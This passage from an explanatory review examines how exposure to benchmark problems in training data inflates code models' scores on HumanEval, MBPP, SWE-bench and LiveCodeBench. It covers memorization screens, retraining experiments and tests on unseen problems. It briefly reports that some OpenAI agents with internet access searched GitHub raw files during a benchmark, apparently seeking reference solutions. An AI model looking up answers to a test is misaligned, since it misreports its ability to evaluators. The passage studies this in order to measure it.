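Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct code, while exposure can raise them. A model trained on the original fix may supply a name that a faulty test requires but the task doesn't mention. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Models questioned the same way about SWE-bench Pro also showed some exposure, but it was rarer and milder, and none reproduced a complete fix.

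### Why reciting an answer doesn't measure inflation

A model that reproduces a fix from a task number has seen that fix, but it may have been able to solve the task anyway. The username fix that Gemini reproduced changes the end of two text patterns, and a good programmer could write it from the bug report. If Gemini could too, exposure didn't raise its score on that task.

The argument that exposure helped is strongest for tasks like the one with `edit_only`, where the description leaves out something the tests require. OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score. The effect would probably be smaller on HumanEval, because its prompts give the function's name and inputs.

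A model's failure to recite an answer is even weaker evidence that the problem was absent from its training data. One of Sela's models was trained ten times in each of three passes through the data on the HumanEval problem `even_odd_count`, where the task is to count the even and odd digits of a number. When asked to solve the problem, the model still gave two different wrong programs. A model can also retain the method but not the wording, or recite the answer only when given a prompt that nobody has tried.

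### Developers' screens in 2026

Some developers and benchmark makers now look for memorization before they report a score. According to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for memorization. Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorization from its headline scores.

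Dropping the tasks that a model seems to remember is better than ignoring exposure, but it can remove only the exposure that the screen detects. It also makes scores harder to compare, because if each company screens its own model, the published scores will come from different sets of tasks, which may not be equally hard.

SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, includes 70 tasks on reorganizing existing code and 90 on writing tests. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the models' successful answers with the reference solutions by the Jaccard similarity of the lines each added. On the reorganizing tasks, similarity averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it averaged only about 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the models mostly wrote their own solutions, though they say this doesn't rule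 out contamination.

The low figures for test writing are fairly good evidence against word-for-word copying. The other figures are harder to interpret because reorganizing code often means moving existing lines, so two programmers working independently would share many of them. An average can also hide a few copies. If a tenth of the answers were identical to the reference and the rest had a similarity of about 0.46, the average would still be 0.51. A model that had memorized a solution's method but wrote different code would also get a low similarity score.

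Raghavendra and colleagues also checked whether models had looked up answers during the test, since the set-up gave them internet access. In 4 of 210 attempts, all by OpenAI models, the model searched a GitHub address that serves raw files. All four attempts failed. An agent with internet access could find a reference solution even if its training data contained none of the benchmark, so they recommend turning that access off.

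## Whether exposure raises the score: training experiments

Researchers can measure how much exposure raises a score by training two versions of a model, adding test problems to the training data of only one, and giving both the same test. When Riddell and colleagues compared problems with and without matches in the training data, they couldn't rule out that the matched HumanEval problems were easier. In a training experiment, difficulty can't explain a difference between the two versions' scores because both are tested on the same problems. The difference could still come from chance or from something else that differs between the training sets, such as the amount of useful training material.

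The gains in these experiments range from zero to more than 60 points. They depend mostly on how often the problems appeared in the training data, in what form, and what the model was trained on afterwards.

### Training on reworded copies

Yang and colleagues produced very large gains on HumanEval without using its text. They had a language model rewrite each problem and its solution, with instructions to repeat no more than three words in a row, rename the variables, swap one kind of loop for another, invent new examples and use a different algorithm if possible. A copy of `incr_list` that follows these instructions might look like this:

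```python
def bump_values(numbers):
    """Give back the numbers, each made larger by one.
    >>> bump_values([7, 0])
    [8, 1]
    """
    result = []
    position = 0
    while position < len(numbers):
        result.append(numbers[position] + 1)
        position += 1
    return result
```

They also translated the problems into other programming languages. Then they fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama, an open code model from Meta, on each version and tested them on the original HumanEval:

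| Fine-tuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded Python copies | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translations into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translations into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

After training on the reworded Python copies, the larger model solved 133 problems instead of 59. The C translations alone added 12 to 13 points, or about 20 problems, so some of what the models learned from C carried over to Python. A developer who removes only exact copies from the training data can therefore still get a much higher score.

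However, a developer who collects code from the web would not normally expose a model to the test this way by accident. The copies covered the whole test, and the models trained on them last, just before they were tested. In the same experiment on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the models trained on the copies 16 times.

The experiment also lacks a control in which CodeLlama is fine-tuned on the same number of exercises unrelated to HumanEval. Fine-tuning on short Python exercises raised phi-1's score from 29% to 50.6%, so it might explain part of CodeLlama's gain. Such training is unlikely to explain a 45-point rise from so few exercises, but it could account for a larger share of the gain from C.

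### Removing similar exercises from phi-1's data

Gunasekar and colleagues instead tested the effect of removing exposure. They suspected that some of the 880,000 synthetic exercises that had raised phi-1's score might resemble HumanEval problems, so they removed the similar ones and fine-tuned the model again.

A search for shared runs of 13 words found matches for only four HumanEval problems, and all four were false alarms. In one, two unrelated exercises defined the frequency of a number in the same words. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore compared the code instead, using embeddings and the similarity of the syntax trees. They tried four similarity thresholds for the trees, from the strictest definition of a match (0.95), which removed 42,500 exercises, to the loosest (0.8), which removed 354,000.

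The original phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval. The table divides the 164 problems into those with a close match among the exercises and the rest, and gives phi-1's score on each group before and after the removal:

| Threshold | Problems with a match | Score on these | Score on the rest | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 | 81.7 → 74.6 | 26.9 → 32.3 | 50.6 |
| 0.90 | 93 | 63.4 → 51.6 | 33.8 → 36.6 | 45.1 |
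| 0.85 | 106 | 62.3 → 52.8 | 29.3 → 34.5 | 46.3 |
| 0.80 | 116 | 59.5 → 52.6 | 29.2 → 27.1 | 45.1 |

Removing up to 40% of the exercises lowered phi-1's score by at most 5.5 points, or nine problems. The losses were on the matched problems, while the score on the rest usually rose a little, as we would expect if the removed exercises had helped mainly with the problems they resembled. But a change of nine problems could also be due to chance, and removing that many exercises takes away general practice too.

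Comparing a single model's scores on matched and unmatched problems is misleading. In the same results, the original phi-1 scored 55 points higher on the matched problems at the 0.95 threshold. StarCoder also scored 29 points higher on the matched problems, although it had not trained on these exercises, so those problems were probably easier to begin with.

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance, because the retrained model still beat StarCoder by a large margin. That overstates the result. StarCoder solved 68 problems with a prompt that improved its score. The original phi-1 solved 83, but the version retrained after the largest removal solved 74, and chance could easily explain a lead of six problems. The retrained model's score is still impressive for a model much smaller than StarCoder.

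Gunasekar and colleagues also removed exercises from only the fine-tuning data. Phi-1's earlier training data included filtered code from The Stack, where other researchers have found matches for HumanEval problems. Outsiders can't easily investigate further because the phi-1 team withheld some details of how it generated the synthetic data.

As another check, a separate team wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. On HumanEval, without the special prompt for StarCoder, the scores were 51% and 34%. Gunasekar and colleagues emphasize that the models rank in the same order on the new problems, but phi-1's lead over StarCoder fell from 17 points to one. GPT-4 gave partial credit, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, phi-1's advantage seems to have depended partly on the kind of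 problem in HumanEval.

### Descriptions, solutions or both

A training set can contain a problem's description without its solution, or the solution without the description. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by comparing four kinds of exposure: only the input (the description, when the task is to write code), only the output (the solution), both in separate places, and both together as a pair. This team is different from the one that reworded HumanEval.

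The study trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on 160,000 Java functions or 250,000 Python functions. For the exposed versions, some of these functions were replaced with material from the tests, which had at most 1,000 items each. Training went through the data 20 times. The tasks were writing code from a description, translating code and summarizing it.

Next they fine-tuned each model on up to 100,000 examples of its task, going through them 50 times. After that, none of the four kinds of exposure made a significant difference, even when the model had seen complete pairs.

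Without fine-tuning, however, GPT-2 scored higher on every task if it had seen the pairs. In translation from Java to C#, for example, its score rose from 21.0 to 34.8 out of 100. When they then fine-tuned it on just 500 examples, the advantage generally lasted for about five passes through the examples and then faded.

The researchers couldn't retrain larger models, so they tested LLaMA 33B and StarCoder on functions from the models' known training data and on versions with consistently changed names, for instance `fieldIdentifier` instead of `fieldName`. Both models did better on the originals if they had seen the description and code together, but not if they had seen only one of them. This is weaker evidence than retraining would give, because the comparison doesn't change the training data. Unusual names could make code harder to predict, although the same renaming didn't significantly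 lower scores for the other kinds of exposure.

All of these scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, and nobody ran the code. A model that has memorized a programmer's variable names can get a higher score without solving any more problems. On the Python code-writing task, StarCoder scored 5.8 on the originals and 4.7 on the altered versions. We can't convert that difference into a change in pass@1.

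The results suggest that matches in the training data matter most when a problem's description appears with its solution, the kind of exposure that raised scores. Copies of HumanEval on GitHub usually have each solution directly below its description. A line such as `return x + y` in an unrelated program may match a solution, but it lacks the description. If the finding carries over to HumanEval, many of the matching solutions that Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack would have done little to raise StarCoder's score.

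### Fine-tuning can bring the effect back

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found that fine-tuning can also reveal an effect of exposure that had seemed to disappear. They continued training four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of MBPP and the mathematics test GSM8K.

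The exposed models' scores jumped when they trained on the copies, more sharply on MBPP than on GSM8K. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, their advantage was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained the models further on separate practice problems that contained no test items. After this, the exposed models led by 2 to 4 points in nearly every case.

The kind of further training also mattered. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the exposed models gained an advantage only on the tests they had seen. With reinforcement learning, they also gained a smaller advantage on HumanEval, which had not been added to the data. In this method, a model tries many answers and training favours the better ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the copied problems were partly good training material.

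These gaps are small for tests of this size. On MBPP, with 500 problems and scores near 50%, the 95% interval for a difference is about 6 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. Because a single gap of 2 to 4 points on MBPP would not be convincing, the evidence comes from the repeated pattern across models and tests.

The disagreement with Yang, Lin and colleagues may be due to the amount of fine-tuning. Their small models could learn the task from up to 100,000 examples and 50 passes, so what the models had memorized earlier hardly mattered. Shorter fine-tuning may teach a model to use what it has memorized without replacing it.

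The number of copies of a test in the training data probably matters too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined models trained on different numbers of copies of the mathematics test MATH. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test text for models trained on fewer than ten copies. It worsened them for models trained on more than ten, as it would if fine-tuning disrupted what those models had memorized.

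### Near-equivalent exercises

Exact copies of test problems are the easiest to filter out of training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that would teach a model enough to solve a test problem even if the wording and code are different. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the earlier training text for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data.

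The search for duplicates used embeddings to find the closest examples and a language model to judge them. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. Combining several published decontamination methods would have removed only 0.6% of the duplicate pairs for MBPP.

False matches could have inflated the 100% figure. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, checking 100 unrelated examples per problem would almost always produce at least one false match. But Spiesberger and colleagues rechecked the matches with a second model, and for about 90% of MBPP problems the single closest match was a duplicate, so false matches can't explain most of the result.

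Their definition of a duplicate is also broad, since it includes any example that poses a more general version of the test problem. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many people must have written one independently. The result therefore also supports the defence that everyday programming has a small number of common tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't search for duplicates of HumanEval, but its standard exercises probably have many.

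To test whether such duplicates raise scores, they then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the MBPP problems and evaluated it on both halves, with HumanEval as a comparison. For the reworded version, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new descriptions and alternative solutions.

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
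| Reworded copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text, not equivalent | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies added about 17 points on the half of the problems that Olmo had seen and very little on the other half. Reworded copies added 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain could be due to chance.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on duplicates improves scores on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related ones. Their clearest example is MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer. Training Olmo on copies of half the mysteries raised its scores by about 20 points on both halves, but its score on a related test didn't change. Olmo scored close to chance on that related test, though, so the test might not have shown an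 improvement anyway.

MBPP doesn't fit this description, because the reworded copies raised Olmo's HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. Olmo may simply have become better at short Python problems. Claude's alternative solutions had a comment above each line of code, so Olmo was learning from the explanations of a model that codes better, as well as from the problems.

After training on the reworded copies, Olmo's scores rose by 7 to 9 points on both the exposed and unexposed halves of MBPP, and the two halves differed by only 1.5 points. Researchers who estimate inflation by comparing exposed and unexposed problems within one benchmark would have missed most of this gain.

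Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a rate of duplication that they consider realistic. They estimated that, for any given MBPP problem, about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates, and they added reworded mysteries to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than versions trained without the duplicates. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the version without duplicates got worse during training.

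That rate may be realistic for a common programming exercise but not for MuSR, since they found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data. The models were also trained on four versions of each mystery in every pass, or 40 in total, right before the test. Copies scattered through a model's early training would probably have a much smaller effect.

### A few copies among trillions of words

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, give the best evidence on how a small number of copies of a test question in the training data affects scores. They divided questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups and inserted each group into the training data a different number of times, leaving one group out for comparison. They also removed near-duplicate questions so that training on one group wouldn't reveal the answers to another.

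The table shows the accuracy of two models on questions they had seen 0, 4, 12 or 144 times. Each model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla model's developers recommended as an efficient use of computing power.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

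Four copies raised the smaller model's score by 6 points and the larger model's by almost 16, so larger models can gain more from the same exposure. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even one copy could add up to 3 points under these conditions.

More training on new text weakened the effect of the copies. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect when it trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount. When the copies came early in training, even the effect of 144 copies disappeared after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test in another model and still found a significant effect of 144 copies after the same amount of further training, so the effect may not always disappear completely.

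Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

The experiments look less contradictory side by side:

| Researchers | Largest model trained | Exposure | Training afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
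| Yang and colleagues | 13 billion | Reworded copies of all of HumanEval | None | Up to 45 points higher |
| Gunasekar and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Similar synthetic exercises | None | At most 5.5 points lower without them |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues | 150 million | Exact pairs, 20 passes | Long fine-tuning | No significant change |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7 billion | Reworded copies of half of MBPP | None | 7 to 9 points higher on MBPP |
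| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 4 billion | Five exact copies | 23 billion tokens, then fine-tuning | 2 to 4 points higher |
| Bordt and colleagues | 7 billion | Four exact copies | 13% of remaining training | 17 points higher, falling to about 2 |

The biggest gains came from exposure at the very end of training. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mainly helped with those problems, but with the MuSR mysteries it helped about as much on unseen mysteries as on the copied ones.

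Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the Chinchilla amount for a model with 70 billion parameters is 1.4 trillion. If a few copies of HumanEval appeared in the first half of its training, at least five Chinchilla amounts of other text would follow, and the results of Bordt and colleagues suggest that little of the effect would remain. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same data would get less than two Chinchilla amounts in total, so it would have much less opportunity to forget.

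The effect could be larger than this suggests for several reasons. Bordt and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and Kocyigit and Yildirim saw a larger initial jump for code than for mathematics. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as copies from GitHub might be. Models also didn't forget completely when they kept training on the same text, and developers sometimes reuse their best data. Phi-1's early training, for example, went through its data about eight times.

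A few copies early in a very long training run would therefore probably add between zero and four points to a HumanEval score. Four points is six or seven problems, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. But the training data may contain far more copies. Matton and colleagues found a typical prompt about 100 times on GitHub, and a developer who didn't remove duplicates could expose a model to it that many times.

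Larger gains are more likely to come from near-equivalent exercises in the fine-tuning data, because these appear late in training and most filters miss them. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

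## What scores on unseen problems show

Outsiders can't retrain the largest models without HumanEval, but they can test them on problems the models haven't seen and look for a drop in score. Researchers have done this by writing new problems in the same style, by altering HumanEval's own problems, and by using contest problems published after a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends). In each case, the main difficulty is making sure the new problems aren't harder.

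### New problems in the same style

To make LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) as new as possible, Matton and colleagues let its writers take ideas from textbooks that aren't freely available online, but not copy from websites or language models. Reviewers rejected about a third of the suggested problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. All 28 models tested in 2024 scored lower on the resulting 161 problems than on HumanEval. Here are seven of them:

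| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | HumanEval rank | LBPP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82 | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82 | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 34 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 74 | 42 | 11 | 7 |

The writers had to create problems that a strong in-house model at Cohere couldn't solve, so these drops don't measure inflation. One problem that no model solved is far harder than a typical HumanEval problem. It requires a simulation to estimate the median number of cards you would have to draw from a deck before their sum reaches a given value.

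Choosing problems this way may also have disadvantaged Cohere's models, since similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Cohere's Command R+ fell from 65% to 22%, while Claude 2 went from 65% to 34%.

Changes in rank are better evidence than lower scores, because harder problems lower every model's score. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. But Mistral Large's lead on HumanEval was only six or seven problems, which could be due to chance. Claude's 14-point lead on LBPP is probably real. Claude may already have been better at programming, and HumanEval may have been too easy to show the difference.

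Codestral and GPT-4 had the same HumanEval score, but GPT-4 scored 13 points higher on LBPP. Codestral may have gained more from familiarity with HumanEval. But it is also a fairly small model, and a small model can do well on easy problems and much worse on hard ones without having seen either.

Most models ranked roughly where they had on HumanEval. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than six places. Because HumanEval scores ranged from 17% to 92%, this is good evidence that HumanEval could separate weak models from strong ones in 2024, but weaker evidence that it could separate models a few points apart.

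LBPP has been public since 2024, and Matton and colleagues acknowledged when releasing it that they couldn't control future leaks. Newer models may well have trained on it.

### Altered HumanEval problems

*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduces EvoEval, a benchmark built from HumanEval's problems. GPT-4 rewrote each problem, solved it and produced test inputs. It then solved the problem again, and if the two solutions gave different outputs, it revised the description and repeated the process. The researchers checked every finished problem by hand.

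Researchers made five sets of 100 problems that ask for something new and tested 51 models on them. The drops below are relative to the models' scores on all of HumanEval, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% drop.

| Set | How it changes the original | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Combine | Merges two problems into one | 78.1% |
| Difficult | Adds constraints or steps of reasoning | 58.7% |
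| Creative | Tells an unusual story around the task | 50.2% |
| Subtle | Changes one small requirement | 5.0% |
| Tool use | Supplies helper functions for a larger task | 4.9% |

The overall average drop is 39.4%, which Xia and colleagues suggest may reflect overfitting to HumanEval. But most of the drop comes from the three sets that are plainly harder or longer, so the average can't be an estimate of inflation.

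The Subtle set is a better test because its problems are about as hard as the originals. One HumanEval problem asks for the number of vowels in a string, and the Subtle version counts only lowercase vowels. Models scored an average of 5.0% lower on Subtle than on the full benchmark. But the Subtle problems come from the first 100 in HumanEval, which are easier than the rest, so this comparison understates the drop. Compared with their scores on the 100 originals, the models dropped by 24.0%. The two figures are consistent only if the models scored about a quarter higher on the first 100 problems than on all 164.

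Even the 24.0% may overstate inflation. A model that has memorized the vowel problem might write the old solution and miss the word "lowercase", though it could have solved an entirely new problem of the same difficulty. Memorization raises such a model's score on the original problem and lowers its score on the altered version. The drop includes both effects, but only the first is inflation.

Although EvoEval's problems are new, it can also favour models trained on similar ones. WizardCoder 33B scored 73.8% on HumanEval and 48% on EvoEval's Difficult set, while Phind-CodeLlama 34B scored 70.7% and 22%. WizardCoder's evolved training exercises resemble the Difficult set, and Xia and colleagues think this partly explains its lead there.

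In another experiment, Xia and colleagues split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. They suggest that models may be recalling whole solutions without being able to apply the ideas separately, but ordinary errors on each half could also explain the result. A model that solved each half 89% of the time would solve both about 79% of the time, which matches GPT-4's 37 out of 47, and 89% is higher than GPT-4's score on HumanEval.

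The fairest comparison in EvoEval uses two rewordings of all 164 HumanEval problems, one longer and one shorter, with the same solutions and tests. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 3.4% lower on the longer version and 4.0% lower on the shorter one. Base models scored 0.5% and 2.1% higher. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, a 4% drop means about five fewer solved.

The contrast suggests that the tuned models came to rely on HumanEval's wording during fine-tuning. This fits the training experiments, where exposure late in training had the largest effects. Having seen a problem before can still help a model after the problem is reworded, so the drop in scores measures only the part of that help that depends on the wording.

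Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, reworded problems more systematically by turning ten HumanEval problems into templates with blanks. In one template, the task is to check whether any two items in a list are closer together than some limit. The items can be "numbers", "float values" or "measurements", and the limit a "threshold", a "minimum distance" or a "tolerance". They filled the blanks in different ways to make five variants of each problem, then assembled the variants into five versions of a benchmark called HumanEval_T.

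Their score is the average share of tests passed, which gives partial credit:

| Model | Original ten problems | Average of five variants | Lowest and highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 65.3, 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2 | 79.5 | 73.1, 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5 | 86.2 | 72.2, 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7 | 79.7 | 75.0, 90.0 |

Every model did better on the originals than on the average variant, by 4 to 14 points. Bradbury and More conclude that a leak is likely, though they call their results inconclusive. The bigger problem is that Claude's scores differ by almost 24 points between variants that are supposed to be equally hard. With ten problems, failing one completely lowers the score by ten points, and each variant also had its own hand-written tests. If harmless changes can move a score that much, a gap of 11 points isn't good evidence of exposure to the originals.

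Small changes in wording also matter outside HumanEval. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) took 750 questions that GPT-4o had already solved on LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. When they replaced one keyword in each question with a synonym, GPT-4o solved 93% of them. They attribute the drop to memorization, but a model whose answers vary would probably fail some of these questions on a second try even with the original wording.

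### Problems published after the training cutoff

Contest sites publish new problems every week, so researchers can compare a model's scores on older problems, which may be in its training data, with its scores on problems published after its training cutoff.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 52 models on 511 problems, recording when each was published on the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder between May 2023 and May 2024. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model showed the clearest drop. It solved about 60% of LeetCode's problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's score also fell on problems published after its cutoff, and Codestral's fell from 36.5% on problems published through January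 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

Jain and colleagues had two reasons to think that the newer problems weren't simply harder. GPT-4-Turbo, the Claude 3 models and several others showed no comparable drop. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o drops also appeared mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek's model had trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

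They also plotted each model's score on HumanEval+ against its score on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. The correlation was only 0.72, and the models formed two groups. Base and commercial models each did about as well on one test as on the other, while many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's smallest tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Its 33-billion-parameter version trailed GPT-4-Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 on LiveCodeBench.

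Jain and colleagues read this as possible overfitting to HumanEval. They also suggest that the open models' fine-tuning data was less varied. The plot can't distinguish these explanations, because a model trained heavily on short Python functions would fall in the second group even if it had never seen a HumanEval problem. Either way, HumanEval+ scores alone would have badly misled a developer about how these models compare on contest problems.

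### GitHub copies as a natural experiment

In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested for this pattern on about 8,100 Codeforces problems. They measured exposure by how often a problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub projects. If exposure helps, GPT-4 should do better on problems that appear more often, but only on those published before its training cutoff in September 2021.

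A regression estimated how the share of tests GPT-4 passed depended on a problem's GitHub mentions, allowing for Codeforces' own difficulty ratings. For problems published before GPT-4's training cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of mentions multiplied the odds of passing a test by 1.045, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 51%. For later problems, the multiplier was 1.000, meaning no effect. Popular problems might be easier in ways the ratings miss, but that should have helped GPT-4 after the cutoff too.

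The regression treats each test as a separate result, but a wrong program usually fails many tests at once, so the estimates are probably less certain than they look. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the effects before and after the cutoff were too close to tell apart. The GPT-4 result is still fairly persuasive evidence that copies on GitHub helped, though only by a small amount per problem.

The effect was much larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. Each unit of mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of solving a puzzle by 1.478, and it solved none of the 72 puzzles published after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues asked for the final answer without any code. Hardly anyone could work out most of these answers without a computer, so the task tested little besides memory. A model can rely much more on skill when it writes a function for HumanEval.

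### Harder or less familiar?

Scores can drop after a model's training cutoff because the newer problems are harder, even if the model hadn't memorized the older ones. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asked models to write test cases for LeetCode programs. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on programs newer than its October 2023 cutoff, but so did three models with later cutoffs, which could have seen all the programs in training. The newer programs were harder because the average path that a test had to follow through the code grew from 220 statements to 289.

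Jo and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing questions that LeetCode gives the same label (easy, medium or hard). GPT-4o did worse on newer medium and hard questions than on older ones, but not on newer easy questions. Because there are only three labels, the newer "hard" questions could still be harder than the older ones.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) proved in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff cannot, alone, show whether exposure raised the earlier score. That score combines what the model would have scored without exposure and what it gained from exposure, and nobody can observe the first part. They demonstrated the problem with questions about events that were all settled after the models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of five leading models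 still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models know more about the world close to their cutoff. This matters less for programming puzzles, but a difference in difficulty between older and newer puzzles can also create a score gap that looks like the effect of exposure.

Their remedy is to compare the model with others whose cutoffs are later than all of the problems:

jump = (model − others) before the cutoff − (model − others) after it

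Suppose a model falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the later models fall from 80% to 74%. The jump is (50 − 80) − (35 − 74), or 9 points. The later models could have seen every problem, so their six-point fall suggests that the problems got harder. The formula subtracts those six points from the first model's 15-point fall.

Zhang and Stadie applied this method to LiveCodeBench and found a jump of 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date they tried. This is the best evidence here that exposure raised the scores of large commercial models on code. The estimates could be somewhat too high if the stronger comparison models coped better with harder problems, but then similar jumps should have appeared at other dates. The effect on HumanEval could be larger or smaller than on LiveCodeBench.

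*AlgoBench* (2026) combined dates with altered problems. From its figures for GPT-4o we can work out the scores on both versions:

| Year of the problem | Original | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4 | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 63.8 | 40.7 | 23.1 |

GPT-4o scored 18.6 points lower on the original problems from 2024 than on those from 2020, but only slightly lower on the altered versions. This suggests that it had seen the 2020 originals, because harder problems should have lowered both scores. The 2024 problems appeared after GPT-4o's cutoff, so exposure can't explain the 23-point gap between its scores on the original and altered versions. The altered versions must be harder for some other reason. Only the remaining 15 points of the 2020 gap could plausibly come from having seen the originals, so *AlgoBench* goes too far in treating the whole gap as a measure of how much of a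 score can come from memorization.

### Dated benchmarks in 2026

These methods need a steady supply of new problems. For a review that runs to October 2026, Kadam could still use LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate set of harder contest problems, to test models on contests held after all of their cutoffs. But the supply shrinks with each new model. For a model with a mid-2026 cutoff, any dated benchmark can offer only a few months of unseen problems, however often its makers update it.

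LiveCodeBench, the benchmark that exposed flaws in HumanEval scores, now has the same flaws. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard has Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores are saturated. Most of the benchmark's coding problems are also old enough for a current model to have trained on them.

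Current models also do well on harder and more recent contests. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 78.2% of LiveCodeBench Pro on a single attempt and, averaged over many runs, 69.6% of the 12 problems from the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest. The researchers removed these problems from their own models' training data but could not control what DeepSeek trained on. The scores count as results on unseen problems only if DeepSeek's training data ended before the contests.

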